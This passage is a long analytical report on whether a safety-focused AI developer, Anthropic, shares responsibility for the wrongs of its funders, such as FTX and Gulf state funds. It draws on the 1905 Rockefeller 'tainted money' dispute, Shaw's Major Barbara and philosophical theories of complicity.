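# When a safety-focused AI developer becomes complicit in the harms of its funders

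## Who pays for frontier AI, and what complicity means

Anthropic, an American AI developer founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, says its purpose is safety. It is best known for its Claude models. Like its competitors, it has paid for much of its growth with investors' money, and some of those investors fit poorly with its stated aims. They include the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, and investment bodies owned by the governments of Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Amazon and Google, which develop their own AI models, have committed tens of billions of dollars.

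Critics ask whether a company that takes such money shares in the wrongs of the people who supply it. In this report, *the lab* is any AI developer that receives money and says that safety is its purpose, and *the funder* is anyone who supplies its capital by buying shares, lending or giving. When does taking the money make the lab complicit? Moral philosophers, lawyers and Catholic theologians have long worked on versions of this problem, but they have mostly considered getaway drivers, arms sellers and obedient servants, and seldom companies that sell shares.

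### Why a lab needs outside capital

A frontier model is one near the limit of what AI can currently do. Training one requires enormous numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and answering customers' requests takes still more. In mid-2026 Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). One investor described the company's position as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

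KSL's *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters factbox from October 2026, puts Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's cloud services at more than $100 billion over ten years. In May Anthropic (2026) listed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity, and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A lab has to sign for capacity on that scale before it knows what customers will pay for the resulting models. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times the figure a year earlier. Even with that growth, investors cover the gap because the spending comes before the sales.

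This explains why a lab needs capital, but it doesn't show that the lab needs any particular funder's capital, since many others may be willing to supply it.

### Who has funded Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first institutional round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, led the next round and was the first funder to become a problem. Anthropic announced the $580 million round on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). It also named two of his close colleagues as investors: Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Anthropic then had about 40 employees. It said it would use the money to build large-scale experimental infrastructure for studying the safety of big models.

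FTX paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic. The Block dates the purchase to 2021, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement. If all of the money went into the 2022 round, FTX supplied most of that round's funding.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its Anthropic shares passed to the bankruptcy estate, which sold them in 2024 to help repay customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* reported that Anthropic's founders could reject prospective buyers but took no part in the fundraising, and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabian money because of national security concerns. The Block attributes the same exclusion to FTX, as the seller. Both accounts are based on CNBC's reporting, which relied on anonymous sources, so it remains unclear who made the decision.

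The line, whoever drew it, ran between two neighbouring monarchies. In March 2024 the FTX estate sold $884 million of shares to 24 buyers, including $500 million to ATIC, a state-owned investment company in Abu Dhabi. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, bought another $50 million of the estate's shares that year, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. The estate later sold its remaining shares for about $452 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. All of this money went to the estate, and none to Anthropic. If the founders did hold a veto, their part in Abu Dhabi's entry was deciding not to use it.

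Direct investment by Gulf states began the following year. In a 2025 memo to staff, quoted by The American Bazaar, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries". That September, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), among the significant investors in a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), Anthropic had previously ignored this source of capital. Semafor goes further, reporting that the company had first ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds, and then backtracked.

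Abu Dhabi invests in AI mainly through MGX, a state-backed company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea for MGX to 2023, shortly after ChatGPT launched. Its founding partners were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

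On 12 February Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion, with MGX as one of several co-leads and QIA again among the significant investors. A co-lead may contribute only a small share of a round. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX was discussing a contribution of hundreds of millions of dollars, at most a few per cent of the round. MGX invested again in the $65 billion round that Anthropic announced on 28 May, at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's list of significant investors in that round omits QIA, but Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA took part.

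The two American technology companies, Amazon and Google, have committed much larger sums. According to the KSL factbox, Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $20 billion more. Google has committed up to $40 billion, starting with $10 billion. Some of this money returns to the two companies because Anthropic buys computing from both. Both are also its shareholders and competitors.

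Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls it the largest initial public offering in history. MGX bought more shares in the offering. Since then, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to become a part-owner without Anthropic's permission. In ordinary trading on the exchange, as in the FTX estate's sale, the buyer's money goes to the previous shareholder and not to Anthropic.

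Anthropic's American rivals have taken money from the same source. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led a $122 billion round at OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round at xAI.

### The charges against the funders, and their replies

A developer can be complicit only in wrongs that happened, so it matters whether the allegations against its funders are true. The broadest allegations concern the UAE. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* is openly hostile, but its description of Emirati repression relies on documents from other sources. The US State Department's human rights report for 2024 lists credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of individuals in other countries. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the UAE 18 out of 100. The country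 has no political parties and no free press, and speech that causes "damage to national unity" can bring life imprisonment or a death sentence.

MGX is linked to this record through its chair, Tahnoun, who also chairs G42 and oversees national security and intelligence. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the Emirati government was using a messaging app called ToTok for covert surveillance. The following year Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tied the app to Tahnoun and G42. A former G42 engineer later told *Wired* that AI had analysed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious. If these accounts are right, MGX's connection to the surveillance goes beyond state ownership, because one man heads both the investor and the apparatus that critics accuse. G42 declined to comment to *The Intercept*, and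 MGX did not respond. The Emirati foreign ministry denied a similar charge in 2021, when it called newspaper reports that the government used the Pegasus phone spyware categorically false.

A second charge against the UAE concerns Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. In an early 2024 report, United Nations experts found allegations that the UAE was sending weapons to the Rapid Support Forces through Chad to be credible. The UAE denies arming either side and says its flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid. The International Court of Justice dismissed Sudan's case over the alleged shipments in May 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether they took place.

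The complaint against Qatar is about the treatment of migrants, who make up the great majority of its workforce. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have documented unpaid wages, illegal recruitment fees and unexplained deaths, particularly during construction for the 2022 football World Cup. Qatar's government responds that it ended the rule requiring workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs and introduced a minimum wage that covers migrants. The human rights groups reply that enforcement is weak. These charges are against the Qatari state and employers in the country. QIA is connected to them because it invests for the state, but no single person links it to the abuses in the way that Tahnoun links MGX to surveillance.

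Only the FTX charge has gone through a criminal trial. Prosecutors said that Bankman-Fried had moved customers' deposits to Alameda and spent them on political donations, property and investments, including the Anthropic stake. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Ellison and Singh pleaded guilty and testified against him. Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty and told the jury that he had made mistakes but had defrauded nobody. He has since maintained that FTX was never insolvent.

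### What complicity is, and why the lab is an odd accomplice

To be complicit is to share responsibility for a wrong that someone else, the *principal wrongdoer*, commits. In a bank robbery, the principals are the people who take the money, and the getaway driver is complicit. Although the driver robs nobody and the robbers act by their own choice, most people think the driver is partly responsible for the robbery.

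An accomplice can bear much less blame than the principal, and someone can be morally complicit without having broken any law. But a connection to the wrongdoers isn't enough. The robbers' landlord and the café where they had breakfast are both connected to them, and neither is complicit for that reason alone. Theories of complicity are largely attempts to say which connections count. Some require a contribution, meaning an act that helps the principal commit the wrong, while others require shared intent, meaning that the accomplice must aim at the wrongdoer's end or join a plan to reach it.

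In the textbook examples, the accomplice gives the wrongdoer something, such as a lift, a weapon or a password, whereas a lab receives money from its funder. When a state's fund buys $1 billion of newly issued shares in the lab, the state has $1 billion less in cash that day to spend on police or weapons. If the purchase helps the state do wrong, the help must come from what the state gets in return. It gets at least the shares, which carry a claim on future profits, and it may also get respectability, access to technology, or some influence over the lab's decisions.

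So a lab that takes funding is more like a seller of goods than a getaway driver. A shopkeeper who sells a gangster a van also takes the gangster's money, and whether the sale was wrong depends on what was sold and what the shopkeeper knew about its use. Unlike a van, a share in the lab can't be used in a robbery, and at a fair price it leaves the buyer no richer at the moment of sale. The funder gains later, if the lab prospers. A donor gets nothing back except perhaps gratitude and a better reputation.

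Timing further complicates the FTX case. The wrong was taking customers' deposits, and to the extent that the money invested in Anthropic came from those deposits, they were taken before the investment. Nobody can help with a theft that is already complete, but a person can still hold or hide the proceeds. Criminal law generally treats that as a separate offence, such as receiving stolen goods, which requires some knowledge of where the goods came from. The public learned what had happened at FTX about six months after Anthropic announced the funding round.

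### Three ways money can be bad

Much of the argument over "dirty money" conflates three complaints, about where the money came from, why the funder is offering it, and what the funder will do with the proceeds.

A complaint about the *source* of money concerns how the funder got it. Stolen money belongs to somebody else, whatever the funder hopes to do with it. Bankman-Fried presented himself as a philanthropist worried about the risks of AI, so his aims, taken at face value, were close to the lab's own. The fault lay in where his money came from. Gulf funds look different on this score because their wealth comes largely from legal sales of oil and gas. But the philosopher Leif Wenar argues in *Blood Oil* (2015) that a country's natural resources belong to its people, and that rulers who do not answer to the people are selling stolen goods. On that view, Abu Dhabi's money is much more like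 FTX's than it first appears.

The funder's *aims* are what it hopes to get by investing. It may want only profit, or it may also want the technology, a say in how the lab behaves, or a better reputation by association. Public statements are weak evidence of these aims. The National quotes MGX as excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", which closely follows the wording of Anthropic's own announcement of the round. MGX also told Bloomberg that investing across several rounds had kept its average entry price attractive, which sounds more like an investor's own reasoning.

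The use of the returns also matters. Even if the source is lawful and the funder wants only profit, that profit goes to a state that runs prisons and, if the Sudan charge is true, supplies a war. It makes little difference whether the fund hands its gains to the security services directly, because money is fungible and a gain in the fund can free up revenue elsewhere in the state's budget.

The complaints call for different remedies. A lab that finds it holds stolen money can return it to the owners. A lab that distrusts a funder's aims can refuse terms that would serve them, such as a board seat or special access to its models. A lab that objects to how a funder will use its returns has its main chance to act before it sells the shares. It can do very little afterward, because it has no say over how a shareholder spends a gain.

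### Four cases

Real funders combine these faults, and the facts about those funders are disputed, so four simplified cases separate the faults. Each case involves $1 billion, so any difference in the verdict comes from the funder or the terms.

1. *The passive stake.* A repressive state's investment fund pays $1 billion for 0.1% of a lab worth $1 trillion. It gets no vote and no access to the lab's technology.
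2. *The stake with conditions.* The same fund pays the same price for the same shares, but the lab also agrees to give the state's security services access to its models.
3. *The stolen money.* The funder took the $1 billion from customers who had trusted it with their savings.
4. *The rival's money.* The funder also builds, or finances, the reckless AI race that the lab warns against.

Amodei's phrase "purely financial investment" roughly describes the passive stake, but MGX's actual holding is much larger. Varghese reports that MGX put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion after the first day of trading. With Anthropic worth around $1.7 trillion, that gain implies a holding of more than 1%, over ten times the share in the imagined case.

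No public evidence shows that Anthropic has accepted a stake with conditions. The closest evidence is The Intercept's review of internet address records, which indicated that G42 and MGX had configured their systems so that staff could use Claude and other Anthropic tools. Ordinary business customers set up access in the same way, and the records do not show who uses the tools, what they use them for, or that access was a term of the investment. The finding does show that a funder can stay passive as a shareholder while its affiliates become customers, a possibility that the first two cases deliberately exclude.

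The stolen-money case is modeled on FTX, but it leaves open what the lab knew and when. A lab that suspects theft and takes the money anyway is in a very different position from one that learns of the theft after spending the money on chips.

Google is the clearest example of the case of the rival's money, since it develops frontier models in competition with Anthropic. MGX is another, through its holdings in OpenAI and xAI. The case rests on the premise that the rival is racing recklessly. Whether these companies are doing so is contested, and Anthropic competes in the same race. The wrong also differs in kind from those in the other three cases, because the funder helps to bring about the very harm that the lab says it exists to prevent.

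## The case for taking the money

The simplest defence of a lab that takes a bad actor's money is that the lab will do more good with it than anyone else would. Charities used this argument long before AI companies did, and most of the arguments on both sides came up in an American dispute in 1905.

### Rockefeller's gift to the missionaries

In February 1905 John D. Rockefeller, the head of Standard Oil, agreed to give $100,000 to the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, which ran the Congregational churches' overseas work. The Board's magazine, The Missionary Herald (1905), announced the gift with "joyful surprise" and said nearly all of it would go to schools and colleges in Asia, Turkey and Bulgaria. Many Americans thought Rockefeller little better than a crook. The journalist Ida Tarbell had just finished a series of articles on how Standard Oil used collusion and intimidation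 to ruin its competitors.

Washington Gladden, an Ohio pastor and moderator of the denomination's national council, demanded that the Board return the money. He argued that Rockefeller had no right to it, and that good done "by lowering our ethical standards might better be left undone".

James Barton, the Board official who had secured the gift, kept adding reasons for accepting it, which *Faith in Money* (Libson, 2016) collects from his letters. He argued that the Board could not interrogate every donor, and that whatever principle it adopted had to hold for one dollar as well as for a million. He also argued that all silver and gold belonged to God, so recovering some from a man who had diverted it was a service, and that "money itself can never be evil". *How a 1905 debate about tainted Rockefeller money is a reminder of ethical dilemmas today*, published in The Conversation, describes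 other defenders. A subcommittee of the Board declared that its responsibility began only when a gift arrived. An anonymous letter-writer thought it better for missionaries to have the money than for Rockefeller to keep it for worse purposes. This last reason matters most for AI labs, because it depends on how each party would use the money rather than on whether the money is clean.

Josiah Strong, another reforming minister, replied that by Barton's reasoning a charity could take gifts from pirates. The principles the Board adopted that year allowed it to refuse a donor who had clearly acquired the money illegally, as a pirate would have, but still let it accept money from Rockefeller.

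The Board had courted Rockefeller for years, though Gladden had assumed that Rockefeller approached the Board. A church newspaper revealed this in the same issue that carried Gladden's protest, according to Conley's *Shall Ill-Gotten Gains Be Sought for Christian Purposes?* (1969). Gladden changed his argument at the Board's annual meeting in Seattle that September. He conceded that a church may keep whatever strangers drop on the collection plate, since nobody could trace it, but said that asking for money was different. The Board already chose whom to ask, he argued, and would never have approached a professional gambler or a liquor seller, so it could hardly claim to be unable to judge donors. The members applauded the speech and then shelved the motion, with only ten voting against shelving it, according to the newspaper report *Will Not Refuse Tainted Money* (1905). The clergy were less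 comfortable than that vote suggests. Libson found that in a survey of members that summer, nearly a third of the ministers had reservations about the Board's reasoning, compared with 6% of the laity.

Gladden's distinction also applies to AI. A listed company can't vet everyone who buys its shares on an exchange, much as a church can't vet everyone who gives to the collection plate. Before it lists, though, the company decides which funds to approach and which offers to take.

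Refusing money could also do harm. Barton had hoped that Rockefeller would give $100,000 every year, about a tenth of the Board's income. When Barton tried to renew the gift in 1906, the Board's executive committee stopped him, even though a subcommittee had recently proposed $20,000 of cuts. That same year, Judge Lindsey of Denver's juvenile court turned down $5 million from Rockefeller for a national association to help children. Lindsey had promised the social reformer Jane Addams not to take a penny of it. The Record-Herald's *Rockefeller Millions for Children Spurned* (1906) reported that "the work is to go forward, but the money is not in sight." If the association never found another backer, Lindsey's refusal left children without its help.

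### Money from the devil

Bernard Shaw's play *Major Barbara* opened in London in the year of the Rockefeller dispute. Barbara Undershaft, a major in the Salvation Army, refuses a donation from her father, who makes weapons. According to LitCharts' summary of the play, her superior, Mrs Baines, accepts his money as necessary to the Army's work. Some critics thought that the real Army would never have taken the money, and others that it shouldn't have. According to Shaw's *Preface to Major Barbara*, the Army instead found Barbara's refusal implausible, and one of its officers replied that it would accept the devil's own money and happily put it to God's use.

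Shaw defended taking the money on the grounds that the Salvation Army needs funds to survive and "there is no other money to be had". He argued that nearly all of England's surplus wealth came from rent, interest and profit, all of which were tied to drink, prostitution and poverty. A clergyman "must either share the world's guilt or go to another planet", because even if he accepted gifts only from sweet old ladies, their incomes would come from the same sources.

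Barton had denied that guilt travels with money. Shaw thought that it travels with all money, but he too concluded that one should take it. In Shaw's telling, Barbara is her father's accomplice, but so is everyone else, and only reforming the whole society would change that, not refusing a cheque. The argument is weak where it moves from "all money is tainted" to "all money is equally tainted". A lab that can't find a spotless investor may still be able to distinguish a teachers' pension fund from the investment arm of a police state.

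The officer's remark about the devil also fits gifts better than investments. Rockefeller's gift left him with $100,000 less that he could use to do harm. An investor expects a profit, and if the lab succeeds, he ends up with more money than he put in.

### The Anthropic memo

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a long Slack message, why the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Wired* obtained the message and published parts of it. Quotations also appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* and, with much more hostile commentary, in Tangermann's *So Much for Ethical AI*. Set out as premises, the argument is this:

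1. *Staying at the frontier is what lets the lab do good.* Amodei treats this as common ground with his staff. The usual reasoning is that a lab needs the strongest models in order to study their dangers at first hand and to influence how other developers behave.
2. *Gulf capital matters for staying there.* Amodei put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more", and wrote that without it, remaining at the frontier would be "substantially harder".
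3. *A purely financial stake gives the investor little leverage.* Amodei wanted investments that were "narrowly scoped" for this reason, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*.
4. *Taking a government's investment differs in kind from supplying it with chips or data centres.* Amodei thought it dangerous to hand authoritarian governments the key hardware of AI.
5. *Refusing alone changes little once rivals accept.* Amodei complained that the United States had failed to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting closer and closer to the Middle East.

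So the lab should take the money, provided that the investor gets nothing in return except shares.

Amodei acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside". He also conceded that an investor with no formal power can gain some from the "implicit promise" of investing in later rounds, because a lab that hopes for more money has a reason to keep the investor happy. He expected the press to accuse the company of hypocrisy. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

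This is plainly right about that principle. A company with millions of customers will help some bad people, and once its shares are publicly traded, it will make some of them richer. But few critics defend a rule that strict. Gladden didn't, since he let strangers' coins stay on the collection plate. Whether a lab may seek a particular government's money depends on the numbered premises, and showing that the strictest rule is unworkable doesn't settle it.

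The claim about hardware could reconcile Gulf funding with Amodei's earlier position. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states. Taking an authoritarian state's money is consistent with that position if power over AI comes from controlling the chips and the models, because the money then pays for a democratic country's lead. Gulf investors could spend their profits on chips, but only if someone were willing to sell them. This defence fails if the money gives investors influence over the lab, and Amodei had already described one way it might.

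The premise about rivals raises a different problem, because every lab can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic can each point to the other's Gulf investors. If each lab takes the money because the others do, none gains an advantage and the Gulf states own a stake in all of them. Amodei's complaint about Washington suggests that he saw this. A government rule binding every American lab would have removed the excuse, but no single lab could impose one.

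### The world with the deal and the world without it

The memo, the officer's joke and the anonymous letter of 1905 are all based on one method, comparing how things would go with the deal and without it, and choosing the better. The moral theory that relies on this method alone is *consequentialism*, which holds that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome. The theory doesn't treat complicity as a separate consideration. If the lab's acceptance helps a funder do harm, that harm counts in full, but no more heavily because the lab contributed to it. Many people who reject the theory still give outcomes substantial weight, including admirers of Bernard Williams's George, who won't take a weapons job even to keep a keener man out of it.

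The method counts only the harm that would not have happened if the lab had turned the money down. Suppose a state's fund buys $1 billion of shares in a lab and sells them five years later for $3 billion. Had the lab refused, the fund would have bought something else and ended up with, say, $2 billion. The deal gave the state an extra $1 billion, so only the harm done with that extra money counts against the lab.

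The benefit of taking the money also shrinks if someone else would have invested. If another investor would have paid $950 million for the shares the state bought for $1 billion, the deal gained the lab only $50 million. A lab can't fairly argue that the state would have invested elsewhere while ignoring whether others would have invested in the lab. The argument works only if money from unobjectionable investors is harder to raise than money from objectionable ones. Amodei's second premise is roughly this claim, which is about capital markets rather than ethics.

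People who reason this way often complain that the public doesn't. The complaint is known as the "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", after an interpretation of quantum physics in which observing a particle changes its state. The blogger Jai Dhyani coined the term in a post that is now offline. Rathi (2026), in *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, repeats Dhyani's definition, under which anyone who notices a problem or interacts with it in any way can be blamed for it. Dhyani's first example, retold in *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics vs Quantifying Sacred Values* (2022), was a 2010 New York programme for homeless people. The city enrolled some people and tracked others as a control group to find out whether the programme worked. Critics accused the city of using vulnerable people as guinea pigs, though cities that did nothing for their homeless drew no such criticism.

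A safety-focused lab can similarly argue that reporters call it a sell-out for taking Gulf money, even though it spends some of that money on making AI safer, while investors who never spent money on AI safety escape notice. The complaint has some merit. Tangermann mentions that Emirati royals were backing OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, but directs most of the scorn at Anthropic.

The New York comparison is too favourable to the lab. If the programme could not have taken everyone, the people in the control group lost nothing by it. A deal with a repressive state may leave some people worse off, because the state can now afford to repress them. The lab also sought the deal and profits from it, so it has done more than come into contact with a problem. The complaint is therefore a good response to blame for mere contact, but it doesn't answer someone who says that the deal does harm.

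### Testing the argument on its own terms

If the stakes are high enough, the comparison seems to permit taking money from any funder. Suppose the lab's leaders believe its work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives in expectation, and almost any funder's crimes look small beside that. The lab should apparently accept, and even seek, a warlord's money.

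Some defenders would accept this, as the Salvation Army officer did. A better reply is that the calculation attributes everything the lab will ever do to one deal. Suppose the lab will raise $200 billion over its lifetime and the good it does is proportional to the money it raises. Then $1 billion accounts for 40,000 of the eight million lives. If other investors would have supplied 95% of that billion, the deal accounts for 2,000. That is still many lives, but a funder's wrongs could plausibly outweigh them. This reply avoids the absurd conclusion, but it also removes the most impressive part of the argument, because the lab can no longer cite the fate of humanity to defend a single funding round.

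All these numbers depend on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which the lab supplied itself. A company will tend to overestimate its own importance, especially when billions of dollars depend on the estimate, and its staff can do so sincerely. Barton told colleagues that letters about Rockefeller's gift ran five or six to one in favour. Libson counted the surviving letters and found a ratio of about two or three to one. Barton had spent years securing the gift, and his hopes may have led him to overestimate the support for it.

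Some critics think that the lab's work does more harm than good. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay that describes itself as a countercase and not a balanced analysis, argues that the company's founders sped up AI development from the start while offering flawed safety reasons for it. If that is true, more money makes matters worse and is equally objectionable whoever it comes from.

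Defenders can fairly reply that everyone who acts has to estimate the value of acting, and that the critics aren't neutral either. But this is a reason to let someone else check the estimate. A lab that believed its own argument could ask people who hold no shares in the company to review its case for taking a disputed funder's money, and could say beforehand what evidence would change its mind.

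Concessions can also accumulate. Anthropic moved in stages from avoiding Gulf money to seeking a narrow investment, and then to a funding round co-led by an Abu Dhabi state company. Each step may have been small compared with the one before. Comparing each new deal only with no deal misses how far the company has moved from its starting point, and each investor makes the next one harder to refuse. Critics see the same pattern in the company's other promises. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of a post whose author accuses Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly walking back key safety commitments and doubts that the company's governance would hold up under real pressure.

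An outcome-based reasoner can answer this by judging policies instead of single deals. A lab can fix its terms in advance (no votes, no access to models, no more than a set share of any round) and ask whether a lab bound by those terms does more good than one that bargains afresh each time. If slippage is a real danger, it counts against flexibility. The Rockefeller gift suggests that slippage isn't inevitable, since the missionary Board took the money once and then declined to ask again. But the Board stopped because its committee feared that a second gift would drive the dissenters to found a rival missionary society, not because it had done a better calculation. A company has less to restrain it if its critics can't leave and take their money with them.

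### Verdicts on the four cases

The passive stake is the easiest to justify, because the fund gets only a return, part of which it could have earned elsewhere. If other investors would have paid almost as much, the lab's benefit is small too, and even a modest harm could outweigh it. The case for the deal is strongest when money is short and the lab uses the extra capital for something that would not otherwise happen.

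If the investment comes with access for the state's security services, two of the memo's premises fail, because the stake is no longer purely financial and the state receives working technology. An outcome-based view doesn't forbid such a deal outright. A defender could say that the services would otherwise buy a similar model from a rival, and that this lab would at least monitor how they used it. Amodei was content to sell Anthropic's services in the Middle East, provided that the company built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy. In the imagined case, however, access is a condition of the investment, and a lab that depends on another funding round will find it hard to cut off a customer that is also its investor.

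Whether a lab should take stolen money depends on what it knows. If it has no reason to suspect theft, taking the money is reasonable on the evidence, and the later discovery doesn't change that. If it does know, the anonymous letter-writer's argument counts against taking the money, because the choice is no longer between the lab and the thief. The owners could have it back. In the real case of FTX, the bankruptcy estate sold the company's Anthropic shares for more than twice what FTX had paid, which benefited the customers whose deposits had gone missing. Judged by results alone, that was an excellent investment. But the shares could as easily have gone to zero, and the customers had never agreed to the gamble. A sensible outcome-based view judges decisions by what people could expect when they made them, and nobody should expect to help savers by betting their savings without asking them.

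The rival's money comes closest to what the Salvation Army officer had in mind. When Google invests a dollar in Anthropic, it can't spend that dollar on its own models that day, and the world gains if Anthropic is the more careful developer. But Google gets shares in return, and some of the cash comes back when Anthropic pays for computing. The investment may also increase total spending on AI development instead of moving money from one developer to another. Whether it is a good trade depends almost entirely on the memo's first premise, that a careful lab at the frontier makes AI safer and doesn't merely make it arrive sooner. If the premise is false, the lab is helping to bring about the danger it warns of, whoever funds it.

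## Complicity as contribution to a wrong

People blame an arms dealer for a killing because the dealer helped the killer. On the contribution view of complicity, such help makes someone an accomplice. Comparing outcomes can show that the sale did more harm than good, but it doesn't explain why people blame the dealer for the killing itself. Consequences still matter on the contribution view, but so does whose act caused them.

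### Making a difference through someone else

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner starts from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave person may have to let lies into the world but need not let them in through himself. The remark implies that people can share in a wrong that will happen whatever they do. Gardner is puzzled by how a wrong can come through someone who makes no difference to it. He answers that accomplices always make a difference, by affecting what the principal wrongdoer does.

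Suppose a woman pays a hitman to kill her enemy. Gardner argues that her payment is a cause of the death but only the hitman is a killer, because nobody can kill, torture or enslave by getting another person to do it. The woman's wrong is causing someone else to kill. Some philosophers think the hitman's free choice breaks the causal chain between her and the death. Gardner replies that the hitman might change his mind after taking the money, just as the wind might change after someone throws a ball, but neither possibility stops the first act from being a cause. If he is right, a lab can't clear itself by pointing out that its funder freely decides how to spend the returns.

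Help that the wrongdoer didn't need is harder to explain. If a burglar never uses the crowbar a friend lent him, the friend tried to help and failed, and Gardner agrees with English law that a failed attempt to help isn't complicity. But if the burglar does use the crowbar, the friend is an accomplice even though the burglar could have got in without it. Gardner explains what difference the friend made by considering the arms dealer's excuse that someone else would have made the sale. The dealer adds his own sales and prevents those his competitors would have made, but the two don't cancel out, because he has to answer for his own sales in a way he doesn't for theirs. He can cite preventing their sales as a justification only if that was why he sold weapons, and an ordinary dealer sells them to make money.

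In his memo, Amodei gives a version of this excuse, that one lab's refusal of Gulf money changes little once rivals accept it. By Gardner's reasoning, a lab can use the excuse only if it took the money to keep a more dangerous developer from getting it. Amodei's main reason was that Anthropic needed capital to stay at the frontier. That reason may justify the deal, but rivals' willingness to take the money doesn't strengthen it.

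This emphasis on motive is open to doubt. If two dealers make identical sales that keep weapons out of worse hands, and only one of them intends this, the potential victims are equally well off. Gardner could say that the other dealer failed to act on a good reason, but that criticism applies more to the dealer than to the sale. A lab that is still deciding whether to take the money can avoid the problem by asking whether keeping it from a rival is really part of its reason.

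### A formula for blame

Gardner explains what makes someone an accomplice, but not how much blame each accomplice deserves. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, offer a way to grade that blame. Hugo Slim's review recounts the book's opening incident. After Lepora gave a health talk in a country at war, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and afterwards wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

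For Lepora and Goodin, a person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to another's wrong, and knows, or could and should have known, that it contributes and that the other's act is wrong. She doesn't have to want the wrong to happen. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, by contrast, makes complicity depend on an intention to take part in a joint act. Lepora and Goodin point out that someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Meeting their conditions means only that the person has "a case to answer", and she may have a good answer.

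People who carry out part of the wrong themselves are more than complicit. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, counts a getaway driver who belongs to the gang as a co-principal, along with consultants who customise and install a database that a repressive regime uses to track innocent people. People who merely associate with wrongdoers, or overlook what they do, are less than complicit if their conduct has no effect.

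Four factors determine the blame for a complicit act: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how much the helper contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes the relation as an equation:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

*Badness* refers to the wrong, not to the person who commits it. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim complies. Jim did the worse thing, because he killed someone. But Sam deserves more of the blame, because Jim acted under duress. An accomplice's blame therefore depends on how bad the wrong was, not on how much blame the principal deserves. If officials in a repressive state have an excuse for what they do, that excuse doesn't extend to a lab that helps them.

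*Responsibility* has three elements: acting voluntarily, knowing that one is contributing, and knowing that the other person's act is wrong. If any is missing altogether, responsibility is zero. Ignorance excuses only people who couldn't have found out, or who couldn't reasonably have been expected to make the effort.

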